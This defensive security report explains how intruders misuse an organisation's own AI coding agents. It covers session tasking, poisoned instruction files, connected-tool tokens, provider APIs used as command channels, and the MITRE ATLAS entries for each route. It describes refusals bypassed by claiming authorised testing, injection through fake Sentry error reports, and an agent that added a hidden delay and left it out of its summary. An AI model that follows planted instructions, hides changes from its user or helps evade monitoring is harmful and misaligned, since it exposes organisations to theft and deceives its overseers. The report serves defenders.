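# How attackers use an organisation's own AI coding agents after a break-in

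## What does it mean for an attacker to use an organisation's own coding agent?

A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, run commands and call other systems to do software work. Companies install these agents on their developers' machines or pay for the subscriptions behind them, and an agent runs with the permissions of the user who started it. An attacker who has taken over a developer's machine or account also controls the developer's agent and can give it tasks.

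An intruder who controls a developer's laptop can use the coding agent already installed there to find passwords and access keys. The agent is signed in and has months of project work on file, so the intruder can ask it in an ordinary sentence where the credentials are. The agent then searches the project's files, and perhaps its own record of past work, and answers. The older method is to copy a search program onto the laptop, but here the intruder brings no program to the machine. At the level of the operating system, the search looks like the developer's tool reading the developer's files, as it does every day.

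The agent did ordinary work for an intruder, and the attack did not depend on a flaw in it. It is harder to judge how much the intruder gained by using the agent, because the same account could have opened the same files by hand.

The intruder's control of the laptop is a *foothold*. *Post-exploitation* is everything the intruder does after gaining a foothold, such as searching, stealing credentials, spreading to other machines and taking data. *Malware* is software that an intruder brings to the victim's systems to do harm. A *resident agent* is a coding agent that the victim organisation installed or pays for, and a *brought agent* is one that the attacker installs or runs on their own account.

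### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it turns some of that text into action, in a loop. Say the developer asks why a test fails. The program on the laptop sends that request and a list of available tools to the model, which usually runs on its maker's servers. The model replies with either an answer or a *tool call*, a structured request for one action such as opening a file or running a command. The program carries out the tool call on the laptop, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next reply. A small repair may take a dozen rounds. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

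The developer's request, the contents of a file and the answer from an outside system all reach the model as text in one conversation. Model makers label these differently and train their models to give them different weight, but the separation is imperfect, and attackers exploit this by planting instructions in outside content.

The agent runs under the developer's account, so it can open any file the developer can open and use any login the developer has left active. Some agents run their commands in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach, but the user can often loosen these limits.

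The agent reaches beyond the laptop through *connected tools*, which are outside systems, such as a ticket tracker or a database, that it can call. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to other software. *Blacklight*, Kramer's 2026 study for the security firm SpecterOps, examined what four coding agents leave on a user's machine. It lists source-control platforms, ticketing systems, databases, cloud services and internal documentation among the systems these connections may open up. The developer typically signs in to each system once, and the connection stays up. These connections are the most likely source of *added reach*, meaning whatever an intruder can get to through the agent but not through the compromised account alone. For local files, the added reach may well be zero. Kramer also points out that an agent's permission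 rules can show where the agent has broader access than the program the intruder is currently running, so added reach is worth checking case by case.

Most agents start work by loading *standing instructions*, which are configuration, rules and saved memory that the agent treats as trusted. A team might use them to record how to run its tests or which directories to leave alone, so that developers don't have to repeat themselves. Anyone who can edit these instructions can influence every later session.

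A *permission prompt* is the agent's request that the user approve an action before the agent takes it. It exists mainly to catch the agent's mistakes, and it is designed on the assumption that the developer is the one answering. An intruder at the developer's keyboard, or in the developer's remote session, can approve the action instead. The intruder may not have to, since many developers tire of the prompts and turn them off for common actions. Kramer noted that an agent's settings on disk show whether it may run commands without confirmation and which projects it already treats as trusted, so an intruder can find this out before using the agent.

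Finally, the agent keeps a *session record*, a log of what it was asked, what it did and what came back. The record usually sits on the machine where the agent runs. Kramer found these records valuable to an intruder even when they contain no secrets, because they show which projects the developer is working on, which internal systems exist and how the team deploys its software. Some also contain passwords that developers pasted into requests. He compared the records with browser profiles and command history, which intruders have long collected and which defenders watch more closely than session records.

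An intruder can read all this without ever starting the agent, and Kramer's tool for authorised testers works that way. It helps testers learn about the environment before they try anything more likely to be detected, a category in which he included abusing the agent itself. Stealing an agent's files is therefore separate from using the agent, though an intruder may well do the first to prepare for the second. Investigators read these records too. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat intelligence group Talos, studies how malicious actors work with AI, using a large collection of prompt logs the group gathered.

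### The stages of an intrusion, and living off the land

Security people describe an intrusion as a series of stages. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an account of spies who used the company's model Claude, names four: reconnaissance, initial access, persistence and data exfiltration. Reconnaissance is learning about the target, often from outside. Initial access is gaining a foothold. Persistence is arranging to keep that foothold when the machine restarts or the user changes a password, and exfiltration is copying data out. Between initial access and exfiltration, an intruder usually looks around, collects credentials and moves from one machine to the next, and may do this several times before reaching anything worth taking. Post-exploitation covers everything the intruder does after gaining the foothold.

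An intruder who copies programs onto the victim's machines risks being caught by *endpoint detection*, security software that watches processes, files and connections for signs of an attack, such as unfamiliar software. Many intruders therefore do as much as they can with legitimate tools already on the victim's systems, a practice called *living off the land*. SecurityWeek's *Living off the AI* gives PowerShell and WMI as the usual examples. These scripting and management tools come with Windows, and defenders cannot simply remove them because administrators use them constantly.

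Remote administration software is a more familiar example. IT departments use products such as ConnectWise ScreenConnect to see and control staff computers remotely, and an intruder with the same product can do the same to a victim's machine. In a July 2025 case that the security company Kaspersky investigated, a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency after installing a fake extension for Cursor, a code editor with AI features. According to SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft*, the extension fetched a script that installed ScreenConnect only if it was missing. The attackers then used ScreenConnect to deliver a backdoor and a program that steals browser, email and wallet data.

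Using ScreenConnect would have been living off the land in the strict sense if it had already been on the victim's system. Here the attacker installed it, which is slightly different even though the software is legitimate. The same distinction applies to coding agents, which may already be on the system or may be installed by the attacker. The case also shows how attackers can use a legitimate tool to deliver malware.

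An intruder who uses a resident agent is also living off the land, but PowerShell runs exactly the command someone types, whereas an agent takes a goal and works out the commands. The intruder therefore needs to know less about the system. An agent may also decline a request, and it leaves a session record written partly in plain language.

SecurityWeek extends the older phrase to "living off the AI", and its article shows how loosely people use such labels. It applies the phrase to hidden instructions in documents that cause an agent to misuse its connected tools, false memories that an attacker plants in an agent, and criminals who build phishing sites with AI web-development services. It also describes how its writer persuaded a model to produce malware that steals passwords from Chrome. Some of these examples involve the victim's own agent. Others don't involve the victim's systems until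 the attack arrives, so a company would still receive phishing emails even if its coding agents were perfectly secured.

### Bringing an agent, tricking an agent, using the resident agent

Reports on AI and hacking often mix three situations. It helps defenders to separate them by whose agent did the work and whether the attacker already had a foothold. An attacker may bring their own agent and point it at the victim from outside. An attacker may trick the victim's agent into letting them in, with instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. Or an intruder who has already broken in may use the victim's own agent for post-exploitation. This report is about the third situation.

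**Bringing an agent.** *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware researchers at OALABS, analyses how a single attacker used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The attacker ran the agents on a server they had broken into and were using as a base for attacks on others. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning up, and passed it on. The server also held records of more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's requests and the tools the agents used. The records documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

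The attacker was not very skilled. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* quotes researchers who found that vague requests were often enough, and that Claude filled in the rest, from finding exposed services to writing the code that exploited them and collecting the data. The attacker got past most refusals by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Across all those sessions, OALABS counted nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, most of them when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The sessions do not show that the attacker made any. They do include a CV that the attacker had Claude edit, which gave a full name and education history.

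OALABS said the models' age might explain some of their compliance, since both were at least a generation behind the best available. It also doubted that stricter refusals would help much, because real security testers make the same requests in the same words. The 14 companies' own coding agents were not involved. The companies faced an intruder with a capable tool, and they could have stopped the intruder through ordinary security work such as patching exposed services and noticing strange connections.

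The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, who ran it on a rented server for website design and similar work. Someone broke into that server on 2 February 2026, and on 16 February the whole installation was being transferred to a server the attacker controlled. OALABS could date these events because the attacker used Claude in the compromise and the agent logged the activity. The developer and the attacker seem to have shared the agent for a while. It was a resident agent while the attacker used it on the developer's server, and a brought agent, though a stolen one, once it was copied elsewhere and aimed at other companies. The attacker's directory also held archives of other stolen copies of Claude, and the researchers took this to mean that the attacker stole them habitually.

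Account theft also makes it harder to count attackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number gives some idea of how many people try to use its model this way, but some of the accounts may have been stolen, and the total does not separate those from the attackers' own.

**Tricking an agent.** Also in June 2026, Tenet Security, an AI agent security company, described an attack it named "agentjacking". It works through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. The key for sending reports is public by design and sits in the code of web pages, so an outsider can send false ones. Tenet's researchers wrote false reports whose text looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asks the agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent fetches the reports through its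 Sentry connection, finds the supposed advice and runs the attacker's code with the developer's rights. The code can then reach cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on planted text. The researchers also reported an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which comes from controlled tests, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The 2,388 organisations have a valid public key that accepts false reports, but each is in danger only if it has connected a coding agent to Sentry and someone asks the agent about errors. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on how many of the organisations Tenet found are at risk. Tenet also sells protection against this kind of attack. Still, the more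 than 100 cases outside the laboratory are hard to dismiss, and the agents ran the code even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June and published on 9 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix it at the root, calling that technically not defensible, and added a filter for one string. Sentry has a point, because the weakness lies in how agents handle outside text, and the same trick could work through support tickets or documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, Tenet advises companies to find out which tools their agents connect to, whether those tools return untrusted data, and what would keep such data from triggering code.

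Agentjacking is easy to confuse with the case of the intruder on the laptop because both use the victim's own agent and the developer's rights, but in agentjacking the attacker has no foothold when the attack begins. The developer types the request, and the attacker has one chance to get the agent to read a piece of text and cannot hold a conversation with it. If the attack succeeds, it may give the attacker a foothold, and an intruder could then use the same agent directly.

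An attacker who uses the resident agent has already broken in and controls the machine or the account. The attacker opens the coding agent that the organisation provided and gives it instructions in the developer's place, and can read its answers and follow up on them. The developer's server in the OALABS case comes close to this, and the cases that Elastic and Google reported in November 2026 are also relevant.

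Requiring approval for risky actions helps when a planted error report leads an agent to propose a suspicious command, because the developer can refuse it. It doesn't help when an intruder is operating the agent and can approve the command themselves. To guard against intruders, a company also needs limits on what the agent can reach that the person using it cannot lift.

### When only the agent's name is involved

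Some incidents with a coding agent in the headline involve no work by an agent. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, the plug-in that puts Anthropic's agent inside a code editor, was available for about 11 hours in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor said 5,000 or fewer users were affected, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

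The macOS security firm Phorion analysed the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the attacker's code was placed before the code of an otherwise normal extension and ran as soon as the editor loaded the file, before Claude Code started. It added the attacker's key for SSH, the standard protocol for remote login, and tried to open a tunnel back to the attacker's server. It also sent out the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or cloud keys. It did not send their values, but the attacker could use the names to decide which machines to visit first. On most machines remote login failed, because the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to switch on the SSH service. The malware still installed itself to survive a restart, and uninstalling the extension does not remove it. Cursor advised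 affected users to isolate the machine and replace every credential it could reach.

Accounts differ on where the tampered version appeared. Phorion said it found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace run by the Eclipse Foundation and used by many editors. Cursor confirmed only that it had appeared in Cursor's own marketplace, and Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed that Open VSX was compromised. Microsoft found no malicious version in its own marketplace and relayed Anthropic's confirmation that Anthropic's systems had not been breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

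Sharma also observed that users had no impersonation to spot, because this was the official listing. By contrast, a January 2026 extension posed as an official add-on for Moltbot, an open-source AI assistant that has no such extension. Researchers explained in The Hacker News' *Fake Moltbot AI Coding Assistant on VS Code Marketplace Drops Malware* (2026) that the fake installed ScreenConnect and connected it to the attackers' server. In both cases the name of a popular AI tool helped the attackers get their code onto the machine, and the code did not need a model to work. A victim's machine may well have had a working agent on it that the attackers could have used, but that would have been a second step after they gained access.

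| Case | Whose agent did the work | Attacker's foothold at that moment | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder on a developer's laptop (the opening scenario) | The developer's | Yes | Using the resident agent |
| Developer's server, February 2026 (OALABS) | The developer's | Yes | Using the resident agent, as far as the logs show |
| Attacks on at least 14 companies (Help Net Security) | A copy stolen from the developer, plus Codex | None in those companies at the outset | Bringing an agent |
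| False Sentry error reports (Tenet Security) | The developer's, at the developer's request | None | Tricking an agent |
| Tampered Claude Code extension, October 2026 (Help Net Security) | Nobody's | None until the extension loaded | Agent's name as the lure |
| Fake Moltbot extension, January 2026 (The Hacker News) | Nobody's | None until the extension loaded | Agent's name as the lure |

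## What can an intruder do through the agent?

An intruder with access to a developer's machine can use the coding agent installed there in four ways. They can give it tasks in the developer's session. They can change its standing instructions so that it acts for them later, while the developer is working. They can use its connected tools, or the access tokens behind those tools. They can also steal the agent's login to the model provider, then use the account from elsewhere or use the provider's service to relay commands and stolen data.

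One intrusion may use all of these routes, and stopping one may not stop the others. Wiping the laptop stops an intruder who is typing requests into the agent there, but it doesn't revoke a token the intruder copied last week or restore an altered instruction file already in the team's shared code. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American research non-profit, has entries relevant to each route.

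### Giving the agent tasks in the developer's session

The intruder must be able to act as the developer on the machine, by controlling the screen remotely or by running programs under the developer's account. The machine must also have an agent that is signed in, as a working developer's laptop usually does.

The intruder could already open local files through the developer's account, so for those files the agent saves work and supplies know-how. With its help, someone who has never seen the company's build system can find their way around it. The agent's commands also come from a program the company approved. MITRE notes that attackers may use models already in the victim's environment to write commands on the spot. It says these commands may be harder to detect because they keep changing, so defenders have no fixed pattern to look for.

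An intruder can use the agent only while they have access to the machine and the agent is signed in. The agent stops when its task ends, and nothing remains on the machine to keep working for the intruder unless they used the session to set something up.

The best trace is the session record, which holds the intruder's own requests, but an intruder who controls the machine may tamper with it. MITRE has an entry for attackers who delete or edit messages in a user's chat history, or create new conversations, to cover their tracks. It adds that chat programs often load the history only when a conversation opens, so a developer who already has it open may see no change. A copy that the company sends off the machine as the agent works is much harder to tamper with, as are the provider's own logs.

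Removing the intruder's foothold stops them from using the agent. Cancelling the agent's sign-in also does this, but the intruder can then carry on by hand. The model may refuse some requests, which offers some protection, but the attacker in the OALABS case encountered few refusals.

### Why permission prompts fail after a break-in

After a break-in, the intruder both requests the agent's actions and answers its permission prompts, so they can approve each action with a keystroke.

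An intruder with the user's rights can usually avoid the agent's requests for approval by switching confirmation off. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a laboratory test by the security firm Darktrace in which the agent's processes ran with confirmation off, so no one had to approve anything. MITRE covers this weakness in two places. In one, an attacker changes an agent's configuration to remove human approval. In the other, an attacker launches an agent with excessive permissions and disables any interaction with the user.

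Adding more approval prompts or wording them more sternly doesn't help, because the intruder can approve them. Approval has to come from someone or something the intruder doesn't control, such as a second employee or a physical security key that the developer must touch. The company can also forbid certain actions outright and keep that rule where the developer's account can't change it.

These measures have limits. A colleague who approves twenty requests a day may stop reading them, and an intruder who obtains administrator rights on the laptop can disable a rule stored there. Blocking an agent's action also achieves little if the intruder can do the same thing from the command line with the same account. The controls are most useful for actions that the account can't take without the agent, which mostly involve connected tools.

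Permission prompts can still help in one situation after a break-in, when the intruder has planted an instruction for the agent to follow later. The developer will be at the keyboard when the agent follows it, and may see a request for approval that has nothing to do with the task, unless the intruder has also turned the prompts off.

### Why defences against hidden instructions don't help

Much of the work on securing agents concerns *prompt injection*, the technique used in the false Sentry reports. Training teaches models to give outside text less weight, and some products scan incoming documents for text that looks like instructions. MITRE mentions a stricter measure, which stops the agent from calling particular tools during any conversation turn that contains untrusted data.

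Defences against planted instructions depend on distinguishing what the user typed from what came from elsewhere. An intruder in the developer's session types where the developer types, so the program labels the request as the user's and the model gives it the same weight as any request from the user. The conversation may contain no outside content for a filter to examine. Even a perfect defence against planted instructions would not stop an intruder who gives the agent tasks directly.

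MITRE's category of "direct" prompt injection includes text that an attacker submits in the user's place, for instance with the user's stolen keys. "Indirect" prompt injection refers to instructions in content that the agent retrieves. Because both are called prompt injection, someone buying protection against it should ask which one the product addresses.

That leaves the model to judge the request itself, which is difficult. It can decline a plainly criminal request, but developers also search projects for lost access keys and ask which servers an application talks to. An intruder may make the same request in the same words, and the model has little besides those words and the project to tell the two apart.

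### Changing the standing instructions

An intruder who edits the agent's standing instructions can leave and wait for the developer to start the next session.

The intruder only needs to be able to write to a few text files, and does not need control of the developer's session. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this against OpenAI's Codex by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team wrote a software library of the kind that projects routinely depend on. During the project's build, the library checked whether it was running in Codex's environment and, if so, wrote a file of instructions into the project. The developer in the test asked only for a change to a greeting. Codex read the new file, added a five-minute delay to the program and did not mention the delay when it described its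 work. The agent had no internet access in this test, so cutting off the network would not have prevented the attack.

OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, meaning a tampered library that the project relies on. This is reasonable while the library is running, since code that can write an instruction file can already do a good deal of damage by itself. It is less convincing afterwards, because a team that finds and removes the library may leave the instruction file in place, where every later session will load it. The agent's changes also reach reviewers as ordinary work under a trusted name. NVIDIA presented the result as a new dimension of an old risk, and did not claim that its library had broken into anything previously secure.

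The instructions can be subtler than an order to add a delay. MITRE lists changing the system prompt (the text that tells the model how to behave before the user says anything), replacing the agent's sources of knowledge and changing the settings of connected tools. An attacker could use these changes to send the agent's output to a malicious service or to weaken the controls on what the agent may do. The changes outlast any single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. MITRE covers saved memory in a separate entry. Users normally add to an agent's memory by asking it to remember something, so an intruder in the session can do the same and may not need to edit a file.

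**Shared repositories.** Many teams keep an agent's project instructions in the same repository as the code, so that everyone works by the same rules. If an intruder changes those instructions, colleagues receive the change when they next fetch the code, and their agents may load it and act on it with the colleagues' access rights. One of those colleagues may have access to production systems that the developer whose machine was compromised first never had. The intruder may not even need to compromise a machine, because a stolen login with permission to change the repository is enough.

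Intruders give up some control in exchange. They can't choose when a colleague starts the agent, and they can't answer its questions. They see the result only if their instructions also include a way to send it back to them.

Changes an intruder makes to the agent's instructions survive a restart, a password change and the removal of any malware. They last until someone restores the files, so an incident team that has cleaned a developer's laptop should also compare the agent's instructions and memory with a known good copy.

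The evidence an intruder leaves depends on where the changed files are. For a shared repository, the version history records the time, the account name and the exact text of each change. This is very good evidence, although the account may be the victim's. A change on a single machine may leave much less. NVIDIA's library created a file that version control was not tracking, so the project's history had no record of it. Session records can still help, because they show the agent doing things that nobody in the conversation asked for.

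NVIDIA recommends locking each project to exact library versions, watching instruction files for unexpected changes and protecting those files with endpoint security tools. For shared repositories, the most useful step is probably to require a second person to approve changes to an agent's instructions, as many teams already do for code. Reviewers also have to read the agent's proposed code changes, because in the NVIDIA test the delay was missing from the summary but visible in the code.

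### Using the connected tools and the tokens behind them

An intruder can have the agent call its connected tools to reach the systems behind them. They can also find the *access token* for a connection, a string of characters that the outside system accepts in place of a password, and use it from another program.

MITRE (2026) says that agents need credentials for the services they connect to, and that people often keep these in poorly protected places for convenience, even though secure storage exists. In an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, MITRE found that an attacker could collect the credentials of any connected service by reading the agent's configuration files. This only requires the ability to read files on the machine. An intruder can also call the connected tools through the agent. That requires a working session, but it can work even when the tokens are stored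 where the developer's account can't read them, such as on a remote server that handles the connection.

An agent can give an intruder considerably more access than the developer has directly. For example, an administrator might connect a whole team's agents to a customer database through one account with wide rights, because that is quicker than setting up a limited account for each developer. No developer has a password for the database, but all of them can query it through the agent, and so can anyone who takes over one of their laptops. MITRE describes this case, in which an agent has tools and data sources that users cannot reach directly. If the connection uses the developer's own login instead, the intruder may gain only the convenience of a login that is already open, which can still be useful when logging in would otherwise require a code from the developer's phone.

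An intruder may also find more credentials through the agent's connected tools. People leave passwords in documents, chat messages and code repositories, and MITRE has an entry for attackers who use an agent's tools to search these places. An intruder who starts with one developer's access may get a password for a system the agent isn't connected to.

Some tools can write as well as read. An intruder can have the agent put stolen data in an email it sends, a document it creates or a customer record it updates, and the data then leaves through a service the company uses every day. MITRE also lists the destruction of data through an agent's tools. A connection that only needs to read should therefore not have permission to write.

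How long the access lasts depends on the intruder's method. An intruder can make calls through the agent only while they keep their foothold. A copied token works until it expires or someone cancels it at the outside system, and some tokens never expire. Replacing the laptop and changing the developer's password may not cancel the token, which is easy to overlook because those steps feel thorough.

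The outside system's own log is the most dependable trace, since the intruder can't normally edit it, but it may not identify anyone. If twenty developers' agents share one account, the log shows the same name for all of them, and investigators need the session records to work out which laptop a query came from. If the intruder uses the token directly, there is no session record. Separate logins for each developer solve this problem and also reduce the extra access an intruder gains through the agent, though they take longer to set up. To cut off this access, the company cancels the tokens and issues new ones with narrower rights and, ideally, short lifetimes.

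### Taking the agent's own credentials

The agent also has its own login for the model provider. This may be an *API key*, a long string that works like a password for programs, or it may come from OAuth, a common standard in which the user signs in and the program receives a token that gives it limited access. An intruder who can read the credential can copy it and leave.

The simplest use is to run the model elsewhere at the victim's expense, as the attacker in the OALABS case did with a developer's copied installation. This alone does not help the intruder reach the victim's files, which are still on the laptop, but it can expose whatever the provider stores for the account. MITRE notes that a stolen browser login may open chat histories and agent control panels. An attacker with a user's API key can also insert messages into that user's conversations, and an agent that later continues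 one of them will work from the edited version.

**The provider as a channel.** An intruder with malware on a machine normally needs a way to send it orders and receive results, called *command and control*. Defenders look for connections to unknown servers, among other things. But a coding agent already connects to its provider all day, and some providers store text and files as well as running models. An intruder with the right key can leave an order in that storage. The agent on the victim's machine picks it up, does the work and leaves the result there. The victim's network records only connections to the provider's usual address.

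In its test, Darktrace used the feature of Anthropic's platform that lets agents keep notes between sessions. According to Help Net Security, the notes could be added through the API whether or not the organisation used the service they were made for. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette said that a standard API key could access the notes but OAuth credentials could not. He also said that exposure depends on whether a provider offers text storage alongside its models and whether the customer can see what someone writes to it. Darktrace had tested only one platform. OpenAI has an equivalent of the file upload that the researchers used to take data out, but that doesn't show the whole method would work there.

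An intruder needs only the credential to use the account elsewhere, but the channel needs a program on the victim's machine that keeps starting the agent and telling it to check for orders. That program is a weak point for the intruder because it has to survive restarts and run when the developer isn't working, and endpoint detection can look for it as it would for any other unwanted program.

Both uses last until someone cancels the credential. Once the intruder has copied the credential, using it elsewhere leaves no trace on the laptop, and the evidence is in the provider's logs and perhaps on the bill. Using the channel does leave traces on the laptop. Help Net Security reports that Darktrace advises comparing the commands an agent runs and the amount of data it sends with the agent's normal behaviour.

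Blocking the provider's address would close the channel but also stop every coding agent in the company that uses the provider, so cancelling the credential is more practical. Bazalgette advises companies to use OAuth or let staff sign in through the company's own identity system where the platform allows it. Otherwise, he recommends short-lived keys with narrow permissions, kept out of places like command history. An attacker could still hijack an OAuth session, but Bazalgette considers this harder. He would treat an AI platform key as seriously as a credential for a production system, which seems right given what a standard key could do in the test.

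| Route | What the intruder needs first | What it adds | How long it lasts | Main trace | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent tasks | Control of the developer's session and an agent with an active sign-in | Skill and speed, but no new local files | As long as the foothold and sign-in | Session record and provider's logs | Removing the foothold |
| Changing standing instructions | Write access to the instruction files or the shared repository | Action at a later time, possibly with colleagues' rights | Until someone restores the files | Changed files, and version history if the repository tracks them | Restoring the files, and a second person's approval of changes |
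| Using connected tools | A working session, or readable access tokens | Outside systems that the account may not reach alone | The foothold for calls through the agent, or the token's lifetime for a copied token | The outside system's log | Cancelling tokens and narrowing their rights |
| Taking the agent's credentials | A readable key or login, plus a continuing foothold for the channel | Model use at the victim's cost, stored conversations, and a channel through an approved address | Until someone cancels the credential | Provider's logs, and unusual agent activity if the intruder uses the channel | Cancelling the credential |

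### Where MITRE ATLAS covers these routes

ATLAS is organised like ATT&CK, MITRE's older and more general catalogue of what attackers do. Each entry describes one technique, and the July 2026 release labels each technique's maturity as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". "Realized" means that attackers have used the technique in real incidents. Many of the entries about agents are recent. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists entries on changing an agent's configuration, poisoning its memory and taking credentials from its settings among that autumn's additions, and records that an older entry on compromised plugins became the one on agent tools.

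| ATLAS entry | Number | Label | Route it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent | AML.T0108 | Demonstrated | Giving tasks, changing instructions |
| Deploy AI Agent | AML.T0103 | Realized | Giving tasks, when the intruder starts a new agent |
| AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0053 | Demonstrated | Giving tasks, using connected tools |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0081 | Demonstrated | Changing instructions |
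| AI Agent Context Poisoning | AML.T0080 | Demonstrated | Changing instructions, through saved memory |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | AML.T0083 | Demonstrated | Using connected tools, with copied tokens |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | AML.T0098 | Demonstrated | Using connected tools |
| Data from AI Services | AML.T0085 | Demonstrated | Using connected tools |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | AML.T0086 | Realized | Using connected tools |
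| Application Access Token | AML.T0091.000 | Demonstrated | Taking credentials |
| AI Service API | AML.T0096 | Realized | Taking credentials, for the channel |

None of these entries exactly matches an intruder who types instructions to the agent in the developer's session. The AI Agent entry is the closest in subject, since it covers attackers who abuse agents already on the victim's system for command and control. But it describes an attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection and keeps control by changing its configuration or memory. The entry on tool invocation is broader and refers only to attackers who use their access to an agent. A security team that records incidents by ATLAS number would probably need both, with a note that the intruder was acting as the user. The entry on configuration mentions agents that share settings, but it doesn't mention repositories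 or colleagues.

The label "Realized" applies to a technique in general, and attackers may have used it in circumstances quite different from those this report covers. For example, according to Zenity, a security company that contributed to the catalogue, the AI Service API entry was inspired by SesameOp, a backdoor (a type of malware) that received its orders through an OpenAI service for building assistants. The attackers hid the malware's traffic inside an AI service, but the label does not show that they used anyone's coding agent. The entry on exfiltration through an agent's tools also includes attacks that use planted instructions or malicious tools, where the attacker has no foothold at the start.

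In June 2026 MITRE added a related entry, AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114), labelled "Demonstrated". It covers malware that operates a browser and exchanges messages with a public AI assistant through its website. Some of these websites need no account, so the defender has no key to cancel. Malware could do this on a company machine that has no coding agent.

The catalogues give less help with defending against these techniques. In D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive measures, the pages for AI Agent and AI Service API don't yet define any *artifacts*, the files, processes and connections that would link an attack to a defence. MITRE's *AI Agent* asks readers to contribute some. Many security teams plan their detection around ATT&CK and don't use ATLAS. The ATT&CK release of 13 October 2026 is worth checking for these teams, because MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces new AI-focused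 and AI-enabled techniques in the part that covers company networks.

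## Has this happened in real intrusions, and how often?

This has happened in real intrusions, but the public record is short. Since August 2025, researchers have described several intrusions in which attackers used the victim's own AI agent or changed its settings so that it fetched their malware. The attackers also used malware in nearly all of these intrusions. The clearest exception is an intrusion on a Mac that the security company Elastic reported in November 2026.

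The cases are graded by the strength of the evidence for the agent's role. A case is *confirmed by investigators* if the people who examined the victim's systems identified an intruder and described what the agent did. It is *reported by one vendor* if a security company described a method that attackers used but gave no details of any one break-in. It is *inferred* if the agent's role is deduced from other facts. The break-in itself can be certain even when the agent's role is doubtful.

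### Credential stealers that used installed AI tools

In August 2025 attackers published tampered versions of Nx, a software build tool, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Installing one of these versions ran malware that collected passwords, keys and access tokens. The malware also checked the machine for AI command-line tools, including Claude Code, and reportedly prompted them to find files likely to hold secrets. It then uploaded the stolen data to public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

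In this case, an agent already on the developer's machine did work for an attacker, but no attacker was controlling the machine live. The malware contained a prewritten prompt, which the attackers could not refine based on the agent's answers. The malware gave them their foothold and used the agent it happened to find there as a search tool.

It is unclear how much the agents added, because ordinary credential-stealing malware already searches well. Datadog Security Labs examined one such family, Shai-Hulud, whose code is now public, and found lists of more than 100 sensitive locations for each operating system. The lists cover cloud logins, cryptocurrency wallets, messaging programs, command histories and the settings of AI development tools. Shai-Hulud reads all of these directly, without an agent. An agent can improve on this only by finding secrets in places the list's writer did not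 think of, such as a password in a project's notes.

QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that Google's researchers named, also takes GitHub and npm tokens and then has AI tools on the machine look for more. It matches the Nx stealer so closely that it is safer to count the two as one case. Several groups of researchers studied the Nx packages, whose code was public while they were on npm, so the attempt to use installed agents is better supported than most of what follows. What the agents returned on each machine is much less certain.

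In the same period, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified two other malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that call a language model as they run, either to write scripts or to disguise their own code. On that description, neither is a case of resident-agent abuse, because malware that contacts a model directly would work just as well on a machine with no coding agent.

### Two cases in which the attackers brought the agent

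Lists of coding-agent attacks from early 2026 often include the hackerbot-claw campaign and the poisoned Cline package. Neither involved an intruder giving tasks to an agent that the victim had chosen to install.

The operator of hackerbot-claw used their own agent to search public code repositories for weaknesses in the automated steps that build and test the code. The agent targeted the repositories' owners, just as an agent targeted the 14 companies in the OALABS case.

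The Cline case is easier to misread because Cline is itself a coding agent. In February 2026, someone published a tampered release of it on npm that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who updated. OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it was a brought agent because the attacker put it there, and installing an agent falls well short of using it for post-exploitation. Still, a brought agent can be hard to tell from an organisation's own. An organisation that found OpenClaw on a laptop some weeks later might reasonably assume that a developer had installed it.

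### Malware that hides in an agent's settings

From May 2026, researchers described attackers using coding agents to start malware. The technique relies on *hooks*, settings that make an agent run a certain command at a certain moment, such as the start of each session. Teams use them for harmless chores like formatting code. The program runs the command without the language model deciding whether to, so training the model to refuse harmful requests does not protect against a malicious hook.

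SafeDep's *Claude Code Hook Backdoors* lists five npm packages, discovered on 13 May 2026, that abuse Claude Code's hooks to plant a backdoor in developers' sessions. Their names, such as "supabase-javascript" and "ms-graph-types", resemble those of well-known software, presumably to get developers to install them.

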